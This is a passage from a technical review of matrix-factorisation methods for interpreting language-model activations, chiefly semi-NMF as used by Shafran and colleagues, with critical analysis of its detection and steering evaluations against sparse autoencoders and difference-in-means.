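Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, changed the network instead of the data. Their method explains text classifiers and builds on CRAFT, so it uses ordinary NMF and ranks the features by Sobol indices. They applied it to RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, with a small MLP at the end that turns RoBERTa's output into a prediction. They added a ReLU after the MLP's first layer so that the activations there would be non-negative. They then fine-tuned the model and factorised the activations after the ReLU, with one column of A per excerpt of text, such as a sentence.

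The activations are then non-negative, so NMF needs no preprocessing, but the explanation applies to the altered classifier. Jourdan and colleagues say that their method doesn't require training a new model. However, a finished classifier with no non-negative layer would need the extra ReLU and more training, which might make it rely on different features. Their approach also covers only one layer near the output and can't describe the MLP layers inside the transformer.

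Jourdan and colleagues tested the features on beer reviews. The classifier predicted whether the overall score was above 3 out of 5, with 95.2% accuracy. In 994 other reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues looked for the feature that picked out the marked passages with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the text highlighted by the feature that people had marked) and recall (the share of the marked text that the feature highlighted).

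With 20 features, the average F1 was 47%, against 41% for ConRAT, a model designed to explain its own predictions. Jourdan and colleagues chose each best feature on the same reviews they used for scoring, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new reviews.

### Semi-NMF on signed vectors

Semi-NMF needs no preprocessing because its features can have negative weights. Flipping the sign of a neuron's activations flips the signs in one row of Z and leaves Y unchanged.

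In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same constraints on BERT's residual stream, which has 768 entries per token. Their coefficients were non-negative and their features could have either sign. They also penalised the size of the coefficients and limited each feature to length one. Barez and colleagues therefore describe the method as similar to semi-NMF.

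Yun and colleagues mostly use more features than there are dimensions (768), so they need the penalty to choose among the many exact fits. They train on batches of 200 vectors, which avoids processing all of A at once, and they give frequent words such as "the" less weight when updating the dictionary. One dictionary covers all 12 layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so Yun and colleagues expected features from early layers to persist in later ones.

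One of their features responds to "left" in the sense of leaving. In layer 0, its average amount was the same whether "left" was a verb or another part of speech. By layer 4, a simple classifier could identify the verb from the amount of this feature alone with an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The result concerns one word and a feature chosen because it fitted that word. It shows that the residual stream contains information about the word's part of speech, but Yun and colleagues didn't test whether BERT uses it.

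Another feature responds to runs of adjectives. Its amount was 9.5 on a review that called some songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". When Yun and colleagues replaced the adjectives with negative ones, such as "heartbroken" and "boring", the amount only fell to 8.2, while neutral adjectives lowered it to 6.2. The feature therefore responds mainly to the grammatical pattern and to strong language, and only a little to whether the review is praise or criticism.

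*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* applied semi-NMF to an image-captioning system that passes information from an image encoder to the language model OPT-6.7B. For a word such as "dog", Parekh and colleagues collected images for which the system used that word in its caption. They recorded the residual-stream vector in layer 31 at the position where the model was about to produce the word. Each image gives one column of A, and each word has its own dictionary of 20 features.

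Parekh and colleagues rejected NMF because the residual stream vectors they studied contain negative entries. They preferred the residual stream because it combines the outputs of all earlier layers. NMF would work directly on OPT's MLP neurons, which use ReLU and so never have negative activations.

They interpret each feature by looking at the five images where it is strongest and by passing it through the matrix that the model uses to score its next word, which gives a list of related words. They write that nobody had previously considered semi-NMF for extracting concepts, although Yun and colleagues had solved almost the same problem three years earlier.

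Barez and colleagues conclude that classical NMF is unsuitable for neural network activations because these can be negative and preprocessing may distort them. They add that research on activations has largely turned to semi-NMF. Their conclusion about classical NMF fits the residual stream and gated layers, but it is too general because ReLU networks don't have this problem.

### Cancellation and opposite meanings

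Allowing negative weights has a drawback. In exact NMF, if a neuron's activation is zero, every feature that includes that neuron must be absent. An analyst cannot infer this in semi-NMF, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, an input with two units of the weekday feature and one of the city feature has activations (5, 0, 3). Neuron 2 is at zero although both features involve it, because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0.

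In this example the cancellation is real, because the two concepts have opposite effects on neuron 2. Semi-NMF can also introduce cancellation that has no basis in the data, as with the feature z₂′ earlier, without increasing the error.

A second drawback is that the amounts must still be non-negative. *AbsTopK* objected that this splits a two-sided concept, such as praise and criticism, into two features. If activations vary along 100 such directions, representing each end separately takes 200 features. Gillis and Kumar's construction would reconstruct the same data equally well with 101 features, so minimising the error gives no reason to prefer the 200 that a person could label.

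Having two features may still make labelling easier. Parekh and colleagues choose example images by the absolute value of the coefficient, which with PCA could mix images from both ends of a direction. With semi-NMF, all the examples come from the same end. A semi-NMF feature can still represent a concept that the layer is suppressing, so Shafran and colleagues try both signs of each feature when steering a model.

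If two columns of Z are nearly opposite, their coefficients in Y can help explain why. If the two features never have nonzero coefficients on the same input, they may be the two ends of one scale. If both have large coefficients on the same inputs, they mostly cancel each other, and the analyst should be wary of labelling either.

### Features built from the data

Convex NMF restricts semi-NMF by requiring

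Z = AG, with G ≥ 0

so that A ≈ AGY. Each column of G lists how much of every input goes into one feature. In the strict version these amounts add up to one, which makes the feature a weighted average of inputs. Since rescaling a feature doesn't affect the fit, algorithms usually require only that G has no negative entries.

This rules out many of the arbitrary solutions of semi-NMF. In the toy matrix, every column is a non-negative combination of the original features, "Tuesday" and "Paris". Convex NMF requires its features to be non-negative combinations of the columns, so the only two features that can rebuild all four phrases exactly are "Tuesday" and "Paris", apart from order and scale.

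The example is favourable because each feature appears alone in one of the inputs. Suppose the data had only two columns, one with three parts weekday to one part city and the other with the proportions reversed. The columns would be (7, 1, 3) and (5, −5, 9), and convex NMF with two features would return those mixtures. The original features lie outside the range of combinations it can form. If tokens in a language model usually express several things at once, convex NMF will tend to find typical mixtures.

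Ding and colleagues derived multiplicative updates for convex NMF with the same method as for semi-NMF. Let K = AᵀA, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs, and split it into positive and negative parts as before. In this notation the updates are

Y ← Y ⊙ √( (Gᵀ[K]₊ + Gᵀ[K]₋GY) / (Gᵀ[K]₋ + Gᵀ[K]₊GY) )

G ← G ⊙ √( ([K]₊Yᵀ + [K]₋GYYᵀ) / ([K]₋Yᵀ + [K]₊GYYᵀ) )

The activations enter only through K. Reversing the sign of a neuron doesn't change any dot product, so it doesn't affect G or Y.

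The main drawback of convex NMF is the size of K, which has n² entries for n inputs. The algorithm must compute them all to separate the positive entries from the negative ones. Each iteration takes about 4n²k multiplications, compared with roughly 2dnk for semi-NMF on a layer with d neurons. The two counts are similar for a few thousand tokens and the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For a million tokens, convex NMF would take about 140 times as many multiplications as semi-NMF, and K would fill 2 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Projected gradient descent could avoid storing K, since it uses only products of A with much smaller matrices.

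*Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics* (2022) describes a more general version, in which the analyst builds the features from a chosen set of vectors, called atoms, which need not be the data. Choosing the atoms acts as supervision. For a language model, the atoms could be activations on sentences whose topics are known. Each feature would come with a list of those sentences and their weights, which might make it easier to label. However, the method could then find only concepts that the chosen sentences can express.

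## From MLP activations to labelled features

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a language model's MLP activations into features with written labels. The work appeared at ACL in July 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

Ecco's *NMF* tool had already factorised these neurons' activations with ordinary NMF, producing ten features by default. Shafran and colleagues added automatic labels and a test of whether each label predicts when its feature is active.

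### From neurons to the residual stream

A feature z is a list of weights over neurons. Each neuron writes its own column of W_V to the residual stream, so the feature's effect is the weighted sum of those columns:

f = W_V z

One unit of z adds the vector f = W_V z to the residual stream. Because W_V is linear, if a ≈ y₁z₁ + … + y_k z_k, then the layer's output is W_V a ≈ y₁f₁ + … + y_k f_k, with the same coefficients.

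Suppose the three neurons of the toy matrix write to a residual stream with two entries, and their columns of W_V are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The weekday feature (2, 1, 0) then adds (2, 1) to the residual stream, and the city feature (1, −2, 3) adds (4, 1). The pattern (2, −1, 2) also adds (4, 1), because it differs from the city feature by (1, 1, −1), which adds nothing to the residual stream.

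In Llama-3.1-8B, W_V maps 14,336 neurons to 4,096 entries, so patterns over neurons can vary in at least 10,240 dimensions without changing the layer's output. Semi-NMF minimises the error over neurons, so it fits this variation as readily as variation that reaches the residual stream. It also ignores the lengths of W_V's columns, so a neuron with a short column counts as much as one with a long column. An analyst who cared only about the layer's output could factorise W_V A instead, but the features would no longer show which neurons are involved.

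### Sentences and labels

The main data set is small, with 200 sentences. Shafran and colleagues drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features and their descriptions, and prompted GPT-4o-mini to write ten different sentences that strongly exhibited each concept. They then ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small and factorised several layers of each model separately, with k set to 100, 200, 300 or 400.

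Even the smallest of these dictionaries has five features per concept, and the largest has two features per sentence. Most features must therefore represent something other than the whole of one of the 20 concepts, such as a particular word, grammatical pattern or topic in the sentences.

To label a feature, Shafran and colleagues take the tokens with the largest amounts in its row of Y, with the words around them, and ask GPT-4o-mini what they have in common. They instruct the model to look at the tokens first. If the tokens are the same word or closely related words, the label should describe only the tokens. Otherwise, it should describe a pattern in the surrounding text. The label must give the simplest connection in one sentence.

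In layer 0 of Llama, one feature is labelled 'The word "resonate" and variations'. A feature in layer 12 activates most strongly on phrases such as "enacted curfews", "establishing a coherent code layout" and "implement a comprehensive framework", which seem to share the idea of putting something in place. In layer 23, a feature labelled "Historical documentation" responds to mentions of stone carvings, forgotten texts and dusty archives.

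Preferring simple labels can make them too broad. Yun and colleagues' feature for "left" in the sense of leaving would probably get a label for the word "left" in general, because its strongest tokens are all that word.

Labels can also come from a feature's effect on the output. As in Parekh and colleagues' work, multiplying f by the unembedding matrix, which scores the next token, gives the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that input-based descriptions suit early layers and output-based ones suit later layers. Shafran and colleagues cite this finding and use output-based labels for later layers in their steering tests, but their detection test uses labels from Y.

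The two kinds of label can describe the same layer quite differently. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, reused the pipeline to find features for 18 concepts they wanted to erase from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they took 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it and 300 from Wikipedia in general, then factorised every layer, with k = 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama. They kept a feature only if its average amount on words unique to the concept's sentences was more than twice its average on words unique to the general sentences.

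A language model then described each remaining feature from its tokens and, in a separate step, judged whether the description matched the concept. Suslik and colleagues hid the concept's name in the first step because a model told to look for Harry Potter may describe any feature with "wizard" among its tokens as being about Harry Potter. The table shows how many features passed for tokens from Y and for tokens from the unembedding matrix.

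| Concept | Gemma, tokens from Y | Gemma, tokens from f | Llama, tokens from Y | Llama, tokens from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 15 | 4 | 55 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 41 | 22 | 146 | 15 |
| World War II | 15 | 0 | 88 | 8 |
| Mean of 18 concepts | 28.2 | 7.1 | 90.3 | 11.4 |

Labels from Y matched the concept four times as often in Gemma and eight times as often in Llama. One feature in Gemma's layer 1 is strongest on "Ministry", "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls", and got a label about the Harry Potter series. So a feature can respond to text about a concept without directly promoting words for that concept. But the gap doesn't prove that the other features have no effect on the output, because multiplying f directly by the unembedding matrix skips the later layers that would normally process it first.

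### How the detection score works

A label is useful only if it holds for new text. To test this, Shafran and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini each label and have it write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones on an unrelated topic. They run all ten through the model and compute the cosine similarity between z and the layer's activations at every token. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each sentence gets the highest value among its tokens, and the concept detection score compares the averages:

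score = log( mean over concept sentences / mean over neutral sentences )

If the means are 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the score is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the feature matches both kinds of sentence equally well.

Shafran and colleagues chose cosine similarity over the plain dot product because the dot product also grows with the length of the activation vector. With the dot product, a feature could score highly only because its concept sentences produce larger activations overall.

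The ratio causes problems when the means are small or negative. Concept and neutral means of 0.6 and 0.03 give the same score as means of 0.02 and 0.001, although the second feature barely matches its concept. If the concept mean is 0.2 and the neutral mean is −0.05, the feature separates the sentences well, but the score is undefined because the ratio is negative and has no real logarithm. If the means are −0.1 and −0.3, the score is −1.1, although the feature matches the concept sentences better than the neutral ones. Taking the maximum over tokens makes negative means less likely but doesn't exclude them.

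The neutral sentences also make the test easy. Suppose a feature responds to every expression of time but is labelled "Tuesdays". It will activate on sentences about Tuesdays and not on neutral sentences about cooking, so it scores well even though the label is far too narrow. Neutral sentences about months or hours would reveal the error. The same weakness would let the label "left" score well for the feature that responds to only one sense of the word.

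Cosine similarity also ignores the other features in the dictionary. The features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) from the earlier examples have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An input equal to the second therefore matches the first quite well, even though non-negative least squares gives the first a coefficient of zero. The score counts this overlap as a response to the wrong text. For SAEs, the score also skips the encoder, whose thresholds can keep a feature at zero on partial matches. The score therefore measures how well a direction lines up with a concept, and a method may do better when the analyst uses its actual coefficients.

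### Results by layer

In each model and layer, more than 75% of the semi-NMF features scored above zero. That alone is a modest result, because about half the scores would be positive by chance even if the labels had nothing to do with their features. A share of 75% could arise if half the labels were right and the other half were random.

The size of the scores is more informative and varies by layer. In both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small, scores were comparatively high in the first layer.

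Shafran and colleagues suggest that first-layer activations are easier to decompose because they mix fewer concepts, having passed through fewer of the attention layers that move information between tokens. The labels may also affect the scores. Many features in layer 0 are probably about single words, like the one for "resonate", and a sentence written for such a label will nearly always contain the word. A label like "historical documentation" can be expressed in many ways, some of which may not activate the feature. In the last layer, the activations may have more to do with the next word than with the current one, and a label based on input tokens would describe them poorly. A low score can therefore result from a poor label even when the feature is good, as well as from a poor feature.

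Scores usually rose with k, except in Gemma's layer 12, where they fell. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that larger dictionaries find better concepts. With more features for the same 200 sentences, each feature may cover fewer tokens, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe and detect.

### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues compared their features with features from two kinds of SAE. For the first, they sampled 100 features per layer from public SAEs trained to reconstruct the MLP layer's output, which came from Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's work on GPT-2. For the second, they trained SAEs on the MLP activations of the same 200 sentences, with as many features as the semi-NMF dictionaries. Semi-NMF scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and better than the SAEs of equal size.

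The semi-NMF features and the public SAE features differed in more than the method used to find them. The labels for the public features came from Neuronpedia, while Shafran and colleagues used their own prompt to generate the semi-NMF labels. They acknowledge that their higher scores may come partly from Y, which makes it easy to find the right tokens for a label. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the sentences used for the factorisation and those used for the test, so the semi-NMF features may have had an advantage on text in that style.

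The score may also depend on the number of dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically around 1/√d, which is 0.016 for Llama's MLP output (4,096 dimensions) and 0.008 for its neurons (14,336 dimensions). If neutral sentences matched a feature only by chance, a semi-NMF feature would score higher than an equally good SAE feature by log √(14,336/4,096), or about 0.6. Real activations are far from random directions, so the actual effect could be much smaller or larger.

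The SAEs of equal size avoid this problem because they work on the same neurons and the same sentences, but the amount of data may decide this comparison. Shafran and colleagues think that the small data set and the small number of features made their SAEs hard to train, and that SAEs of this size could do better with more tuning. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to expect poor features from 200 sentences. It compared SAEs trained on 1%, 5%, 10% and 100% of the available activations. Many overall measures of quality came close to their final values well before 100%, but the match between individual features kept improving with more data. The detection test scores individual features, so it may particularly disadvantage an SAE trained on little data. The result does support choosing semi-NMF over an SAE when an analyst has only a few hundred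 sentences.

Barez and colleagues likewise call semi-NMF competitive with SAEs only in small-scale tests, and note that there are few systematic comparisons at large scale. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made one on image networks, testing how well features from the image model DINOv3 matched the classes that people had marked in photographs, such as parts of a scene. The SAEs were no better than k-means, PCA and semi-NMF at combining low reconstruction error with sparsity, but their features matched the human classes better. This doesn't contradict the result on MLP neurons, because the network is of a different kind and the labels came from people instead of a language model. But it suggests that parity on 200 sentences may not last with more data.

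*DUNE* (2026) fitted a larger semi-NMF to 400,000 tokens, with eight times as many features as activation dimensions and a sparsity penalty on the coefficients. It stopped at 400,000 because the algorithm holds every token's coefficients in GPU memory. The DINOv3 comparison instead used small batches, adding to running totals of AYᵀ and YYᵀ after each one. The least-squares update for Z uses only these totals, so the coefficients of earlier batches can be discarded.

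### Are the features closer to the model's computation?

Shafran and colleagues argue that SAEs on the residual stream learn directions from scratch, with no link to a particular mechanism in the model, whereas the features from their own method combine directions already in the MLP's weights. The claim about their own features is true by construction, because every f is a weighted sum of columns of W_V, and z lists the neurons that produce it.

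Requiring a feature to be a combination of W_V's columns hardly restricts it, because Llama's W_V has far more columns than the residual stream has dimensions, so the columns almost certainly span the whole space. Any direction that an SAE might learn on the residual stream would then equal W_V z for infinitely many z. Sparsity does restrict semi-NMF features, because each can use only about 143 neurons, and most directions in the residual stream are not exact combinations of so few columns.

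Features are also linked to neurons through A itself, because the factorisation groups neurons that are active together on real text. Any method has this link if the analyst records neuron activations. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on MLP neurons, as did Shafran and colleagues for the comparison at equal size. The decoder columns of such an SAE are also patterns over neurons, which W_V projects to the residual stream in the same way. Parekh and colleagues' semi-NMF features on the residual stream have no such link to neurons. A fair test of the claim would compare semi-NMF with an SAE that has sparse decoder columns, using the same layer for both.

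Working with neurons has an advantage over working with the residual stream, because it connects a feature to the layer's input as well as its output. Before the nonlinearity, the neurons receive W_K h. The dot product of this with a feature z is z·(W_K h) = (W_Kᵀz)·h, so W_Kᵀz is the direction in the residual stream that most strongly drives the feature's neurons. The formula ignores the nonlinearity and, in gated layers, the second signal. An SAE on MLP neurons would offer the same connection.

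Shafran and colleagues also claim as a fundamental advantage over SAEs that Y records which tokens contributed to the creation of a feature. This is only approximately right. Before the winner-take-all step, the least-squares update makes each feature a weighted sum of the columns of A, with weights Yᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. These weights depend on the other features too. For the toy matrix with λ = 0, the weekday feature works out as

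(2 × "Tuesday" − 1 × "Paris" + 1 × "Tuesdays in Paris" + 4 × "Tuesday or Friday") / 11

"Paris" contributes to the weekday feature even though its weekday coefficient in Y is zero, because it helps remove the city part of "Tuesdays in Paris". Labelling a feature requires knowing which tokens use it. Y and an SAE's codes both show this, but semi-NMF produces Y for the whole data set as part of the fit, and with 200 sentences a person can read all of it.

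The small data set also limits which features the factorisation can find. It is unlikely to give a concept a feature unless some of the sentences involve that concept, however important the concept is to the model. The 20 concepts came from a catalogue of SAE features, so SAEs had already found them. A public SAE provides a fixed dictionary for many kinds of text, whereas the semi-NMF dictionary describes how a layer handles one chosen collection. This suits Suslik and colleagues, who knew which concepts they were looking for and could collect text about them, but it makes the method less useful for finding behaviour that researchers don't yet suspect.

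Their erasure experiment also gives some evidence on whether the model relies on the features. They removed the directions f and W_Kᵀz for a concept's features from the MLP weights, changing under 3% of the neurons in Gemma and under 5% in Llama. On multiple-choice questions about the concept, where guessing would score 25%, the edited models' accuracy was 43.7% for Gemma and 43.8% for Llama. Adding noise instead to the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) of words related to the concept left accuracy at 62.2% for Gemma and 76.9% for Llama.

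CRISP, a method that selects SAE features and fine-tunes the model to suppress them, lowered accuracy further, to 32.9% and 36.9%. Both methods did about the same damage to knowledge of similar topics. So the semi-NMF features carry information that the models use to answer questions, but the experiment gives no evidence that they are closer to the model's computation than SAE features are. CRISP's larger effect doesn't show that they are further from it either, since fine-tuning can adjust many weights that a direct edit leaves alone.

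## Steering tests against sparse autoencoders and difference-in-means

Erasing a feature shows whether a model relies on it. In a steering test, the analyst instead adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, and checks whether the text changes as the feature's label predicts. Shafran and colleagues base their main claim for semi-NMF on a steering test, in which its features outperformed SAE features and often matched directions learned from labelled examples.

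### Why readable examples aren't enough

A label based on a feature's strongest examples describes the text in which the feature appears, but later layers may use the feature for something else or not use it at all.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) looked for SAE features that would make the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9b-it answer in JSON. Steering with three features whose labels were about JSON produced the right format in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of answers. Steering with two features made the model answer entirely in lower case 91% and 92% of the time, although their labels were about apparently unrelated things such as audio and punctuation.

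The effect can also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples are disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding a large amount of the feature reduced this to 0%. At half that amount, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

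The effect of removing a feature also depends on context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. The changes for a given feature rarely pointed in one direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects confined to a few directions. Features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy differs each time.

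A feature can therefore be important in a model without having a single effect predictable from a label. Passing a steering test is good evidence for a label, but failing one doesn't show that the feature is meaningless.

### From 112 texts to one score

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 semi-NMF features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They steered the model with a feature's direction in the residual stream, f = W_V z, or with its opposite, −f, while it continued the prompt "I think that".

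Shafran and colleagues chose steering multipliers that brought the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering to seven target values. This makes the size of the change in the model's predictions comparable across directions. Using the same multiplier for every direction would be unfair because directions from different methods and layers have different lengths and effects. With eight texts for each strength and sign, every feature gets 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 texts.

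GPT-4o-mini then scores each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the labelled concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The two scores are combined into their harmonic mean:

score = 2cf / (c + f)

Here c is the concept score and f, in this formula only, is the fluency score. The feature's final score comes from its best combination of strength and sign. The table gives an example with three strengths and invented averages.

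| Strength | Concept | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Strong | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The feature would score 1.00, its score at the medium strength. The ordinary mean hardly separates the three settings, but the harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so fluent text that ignores the concept and gibberish that repeats it both score low.

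The example averages the eight texts before combining the two scores. Combining them text by text can give a very different answer. If four texts score 2 for concept and 0 for fluency, and the other four score the reverse, averaging first gives 1 and combining first gives 0. Shafran and colleagues don't specify which order they used.

Keeping the best of 14 combinations also lets chance raise the score. Suppose a direction has no effect, but one text in 200 happens to touch on the concept and gets a concept score of 1. There is a 43% chance that at least one of the 112 texts does so. The combination containing it then averages 0.125 for concept, and 0.24 overall if all eight texts are perfectly fluent. The direction would therefore score about 0.10 on average. If the label is so broad that one text in 20 fits it by chance, the average rises to about 0.37.

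Every method in the comparison gets this bonus, so it doesn't necessarily change their ranking. But it makes low scores hard to interpret without testing random directions in the same way, which Shafran and colleagues didn't do. Barez and colleagues list random activations among the baselines that interpretability papers often leave out.

### Scores by layer

Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. To compute difference-in-means, Shafran and colleagues had a language model write 72 sentences expressing the concept and 72 neutral ones for each label, then subtracted the average activations on the neutral sentences from those on the concept sentences. This method therefore uses examples of the concept it has to produce, while semi-NMF and SAEs find their directions without labels.

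The next table gives the semi-NMF scores for Llama, out of 2, with standard deviations in brackets. The rows differ in the share of neurons kept in each feature, which was 1% in the main experiments.

| Neurons kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 (0.12) | 0.27 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.29) | 0.45 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.18) |
| 5% | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.27) | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.41 (0.30) | 0.29 (0.18) |
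| 10% | 0.05 (0.08) | 0.23 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.26) | 0.34 (0.30) | 0.27 (0.18) |

These scores are low. A feature would get the best average, 0.45 at layer 23, if all eight of its texts were fluent and two touched on the concept. Even at the best strength, most texts steered with a typical feature probably don't express its label.

In the early layers, the concept scores were relatively high, but poor fluency pulled the overall score down. A change at layer 0 passes through every later layer, so a change strong enough to introduce the concept also tends to disrupt the text's fluency.

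Steering scores also vary widely between features in the same layer. At layer 8 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and since no score can be negative, many features must score close to zero while a few do much better. An analyst therefore can't count on a randomly chosen semi-NMF feature for steering.

Shafran and colleagues attribute the weakness of difference-in-means to noise. A sentence written to express one concept also contains others, and the average includes them. They expect this to be worst in early layers, where each token's activations still mostly reflect that token alone. For a ten-word sentence about Tuesdays, the average would then mostly reflect the nine other words. This explanation is plausible, but the noise comes partly from averaging over all the tokens. Averaging only the relevant tokens might work better, and would be closer to semi-NMF, which gives each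 token its own coefficients.

The table also suggests that sparser features steer better, since scores fall in every layer as the setting goes from 1% to 10%. With 100 features per setting, the gaps between 1% and 5% are mostly about as large as their standard errors, so no single layer is conclusive, but 1% scores higher in all five. Shafran and colleagues didn't test values below 1%, so the best value could be lower.

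Keeping 10% of the neurons gave the highest detection score in four of the six layers they tested, although the differences were small compared with the spread. These figures don't support their claim that 1% is also the best setting for concept detection. A feature that involves more neurons may thus match its concept just as well in the activations but be worse at producing it, which is another reason not to treat detection as a substitute for steering.

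### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini. Shafran and colleagues compared its judgements with people's on 50 examples and found a Spearman correlation of 0.8. This statistic compares how the two rank the examples, and is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly. With 50 examples, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.67 and 0.88.

The balanced sample presumably contained similar numbers of low, middle and high scores. That makes a high correlation easier to get than in the experiment itself, where most texts probably get a concept score of 0. The most important errors there are the judge reporting a concept that is absent or missing one that is present, and a single correlation doesn't show how often each occurs.

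A similar language-model judge has sometimes missed the steered concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered a model with a feature labelled "spain" and got a block of code with a comment in Spanish, which the judge scored 0 for the concept. The judge also gave 0 to a text about a horse, produced by steering with a "cavalry" feature. In a small trial with Danish students, they found signs that people scored somewhat more generously than the judge, but no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

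If misses are equally common for all methods, they lower every score without changing the ranking. But they would still favour labels that are easy to recognise, and the methods in this experiment had different labels.

### Different concepts for each method

Unlike a supervised method, which can be given any concept, an unsupervised method returns whatever features it finds, so Shafran and colleagues tested each method on its own features with its own labels. That was a reasonable way to compare methods that find different features, but the scores depend on both how well a direction steers and how easy its label is to express.

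The SAE features were at a disadvantage here. As in the detection test, they were a random 100 per layer from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, whose dictionaries contain tens of thousands of features covering all kinds of text. Such a sample may well include features for brackets in code, fragments of web addresses or a particular position in a list, which would be hard to express after "I think that" and hard for a judge to recognise. The semi-NMF features came from 200 ordinary sentences about 20 chosen concepts, so they were more likely to concern words and topics found in ordinary prose.

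Shafran and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions separately for the semi-NMF concepts and the SAE concepts, which provides a partial check on this. If the supervised method also does worse on the SAE concepts, those concepts are harder to steer towards. It is therefore fairest to compare each method with difference-in-means on the same concepts. Semi-NMF often does about as well as the supervised method, and this is stronger evidence in its favour than its lead over SAEs.

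Even that comparison has a weakness, because the label describes the semi-NMF direction, and the supervised method has to match a label written for a different direction from its own. For later layers, the label is based on the tokens that the semi-NMF direction promotes and suppresses. Steering with that direction promotes the same tokens, so the test is nearly circular. In the last layer, little more than a final rescaling separates the steering from the output, so a feature can succeed if its top tokens have enough in common to be named and the model can still write fluently while using them.

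The SAE features had labels of the same kind, so this doesn't explain why semi-NMF beat them. Its effect on difference-in-means is less clear. Shafran and colleagues' description suggests they also derived new output-based labels for the supervised directions. If they did, the test in later layers no longer measures whether a supervised direction produces the concept it was trained on, only whether it produces what its own top tokens suggest.

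The early layers don't have this problem, since their labels come from the input. But they also have the lowest scores, some no higher than a useless direction might get by chance.

### SAEs trained on the same sentences

The SAEs trained on the same sentences, with 100 features each, remove some of these differences. For each layer, Shafran and colleagues tried two designs, one with a penalty on the codes and one with a cap on the number of active features. They trained each design at three levels of sparsity and three learning rates, which came to 252 SAEs over 14 layers, and saved ten versions of each SAE during training.

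They chose among the 2,520 versions using four new sentences about each concept. They looked for versions whose codes had few active features and whose reconstructions changed the model's predictions as little as possible when substituted for the real activations.

With so few features and so little data, training was still unstable. Each feature was active on too many inputs when the pressure towards sparsity was weak, but many features "died", meaning they were never active, when it was strong. For Gemma, Shafran and colleagues had to drop sparsity from the selection criterion because it favoured SAEs full of dead features.

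Like the detection test, this comparison provides little evidence about SAEs trained at their usual scale. It also doesn't isolate the effect of factorisation, because only the semi-NMF features were limited to 1% of the neurons, and the ablation suggests that the limit itself improves steering.

### How well do SAEs steer?

Shafran and colleagues' result is part of a dispute that began with *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) that compared ways of steering instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. The model receives an ordinary instruction while the method under test steers it toward an unrelated concept. A language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

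Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of the scoring. A model steered with an "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. It scored 1 for fluency and 2 for both the concept and following the instruction, so its overall score was 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. A model steered with a "China" feature answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It scored 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

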